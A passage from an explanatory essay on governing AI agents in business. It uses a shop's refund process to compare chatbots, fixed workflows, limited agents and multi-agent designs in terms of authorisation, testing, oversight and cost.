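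The objection is therefore largely right, but autonomy still matters. The stakes determine how much checking is worthwhile, and autonomy affects how hard that checking is. Suppose a $5,000 payment is equally risky whoever makes it. If a chatbot suggests the payment, an employee makes it under the company's existing controls. If an agent makes it after 20 steps it chose itself, the company has to build a checkpoint, give the reviewer the relevant facts and keep a record of the agent's steps.

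In practice, a tool that lets a system act without a person usually also raises the stakes, so a company can rarely change the system's autonomy and the stakes separately.

### Hasn't ordinary software done this for decades?

Software moved orders, payments and stock records between companies long before language models, and it was often hard to govern. Rystrøm and colleagues note that programs with hand-written rules already made it unclear who was responsible for a decision, and that thousands of overlapping rules can be too much for anyone to understand. Their example is a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone out of work for more than six months, which looks neutral but may exclude women who took maternity leave.

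The new difficulty with agents is that their behaviour varies. Earlier software already worked across several systems and made decisions that nobody could explain. But a conventional program that refunds the wrong amount will normally do so again when an engineer feeds it the same order, so the engineer can find the fault and test the repair. An agent may get it right the second time. Hydari and colleagues make a similar distinction when they exclude the approval queues and review delays of ordinary business software from their tax, because those costs are mostly predictable.

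A related argument is that agents replace handoffs between people, who also leave out information. This is plausible, and there is some evidence that users are satisfied with agents. Among practitioners in Pan's survey who had evaluated alternatives, 83% preferred the agent, and some of the teams interviewed reported that their agents did in minutes what took people ten times as long. But these teams' agents were already in use, and neither figure measures errors. No study in this field seems to have compared how often people and agents lose information when they pass on the same work.

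The argument is also not a reason to choose agents over simpler software. A fixed workflow that copies the order number from the support desk to the accounts removes the same human handoff and works the same way every time.

### Four ways to handle the same refund

The shop has four main choices. The first is the chatbot, which explains the policy and leaves the refund to an employee.

In a fixed workflow, a model reads the complaint and fills in a form with the order number, the item and the damage. Ordinary software then checks the price and the shipping record, pays the refund, corrects the accounts, notifies the warehouse and sends a standard email. Any complaint that doesn't fit goes to a person.

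A single agent with limits chooses its own steps, but software caps each refund and the daily total, and blocks any payment if the shop has already sent a replacement. In the last design, separate agents handle support, refunds and accounts.

Each column in the table lists what the design adds to the one before it.

| | Chatbot | Fixed workflow | One agent with limits | Several agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
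| Authorisation | Approve the documents and subjects it may use | Permission for each set step | Limits on amounts, records and tools, whatever steps it chooses | Rules on which agent may ask another for what |
| Evaluation | Compare answers with the policy | Test every path | Repeat whole runs and check all six systems | Test the agents together, and again when one changes |
| Oversight | Sample conversations | Approvals at set points | A way to stop it partway and deal with unfinished work | A view across all agents, and a way to stop them together |
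| Attribution | Save the conversation | Log each step under one number | Save what the model received and every action it requested | Save each handoff and establish which agent went wrong |
| What the shop gives up by not choosing the next design | Automatic refunds | Help with unusual cases | Parallel work, and separate permissions for each role | – |

Testing needs increase most between the fixed workflow and the single agent. A workflow with three yes-or-no decisions has at most eight paths, so the shop can test them all, but it can only test a sample of the paths an agent might take.

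In return, the agent can handle cases that the workflow can't, such as a customer who wants only a new lampshade or who reports two damaged orders in one message. Whether that is worth the extra governance depends mostly on how common such cases are.

Suppose the shop handles 10,000 refunds a month and each takes an employee ten minutes, for a total of 1,667 hours. A workflow that completes 80% of them leaves 333 hours of work. If an agent could complete three-quarters of the rest, it would save another 250 hours. The agent is worth adding if its extra governance and mistakes cost less than the wages for those 250 hours. If the workflow could already complete 98%, the same agent would save only 25 hours, and the shop would probably do better without it.

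The shop can get this benefit by keeping the workflow for routine refunds and sending the agent only the unusual ones, which leaves 2,000 variable runs a month to supervise instead of 10,000. But the agent is also most likely to make mistakes on the unusual refunds, so the shop might let it prepare them and have an employee approve them.

Hydari and colleagues similarly suggest dividing actions into green, yellow and red. An agent may do green actions, such as sorting support tickets, by itself. It may do yellow ones, such as scheduling payments to registered suppliers, within set limits. Red ones, such as changing a production database, require human involvement. If errors rise, software can automatically reduce the agent's permissions until someone retests it.

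Too many controls can defeat the purpose of deploying an agent, which is to have it work independently. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that effective oversight can undermine that independence and impose significant costs. Koch and Wellbrock offer a test for whether a rule belongs in the software that checks actions as they happen. The software must be able to observe the event, decide clearly whether it breaks the rule, and step in soon enough. A shop's rule "Never refund more than the customer paid" easily meets these conditions. Nobody can state "Be generous to loyal customers" precisely enough for software to enforce, so the shop should leave those decisions to an employee instead of blocking refunds with a crude version of the rule.

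Most companies in Pan's study had chosen something close to the fixed workflow. In 16 of the 20 cases, developers set the main sequence of tasks in advance. One system that prepares requests for insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, though an agent has some freedom within each task. Only one system could explore without such limits, and it worked in a sandbox. The teams said they had deliberately given up some capability to gain more control. The interviews date from 2025, and better models may have changed this trade-off since. But in mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that it still wasn't clear what flexible, highly autonomous agents could usefully do for a company's customers.

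A fixed workflow can also be a burden. The insurance company's chain of agents was slow and hard to change because it ran in a set order. Hydari and colleagues propose running the independent parts in parallel.

Using several agents is the hardest option to justify for refunds, because splitting the job is unlikely to reduce errors. The best reason to use them would be to separate the power to approve a refund from the power to pay it, but checks in the payment software provide much of that protection at a lower cost.
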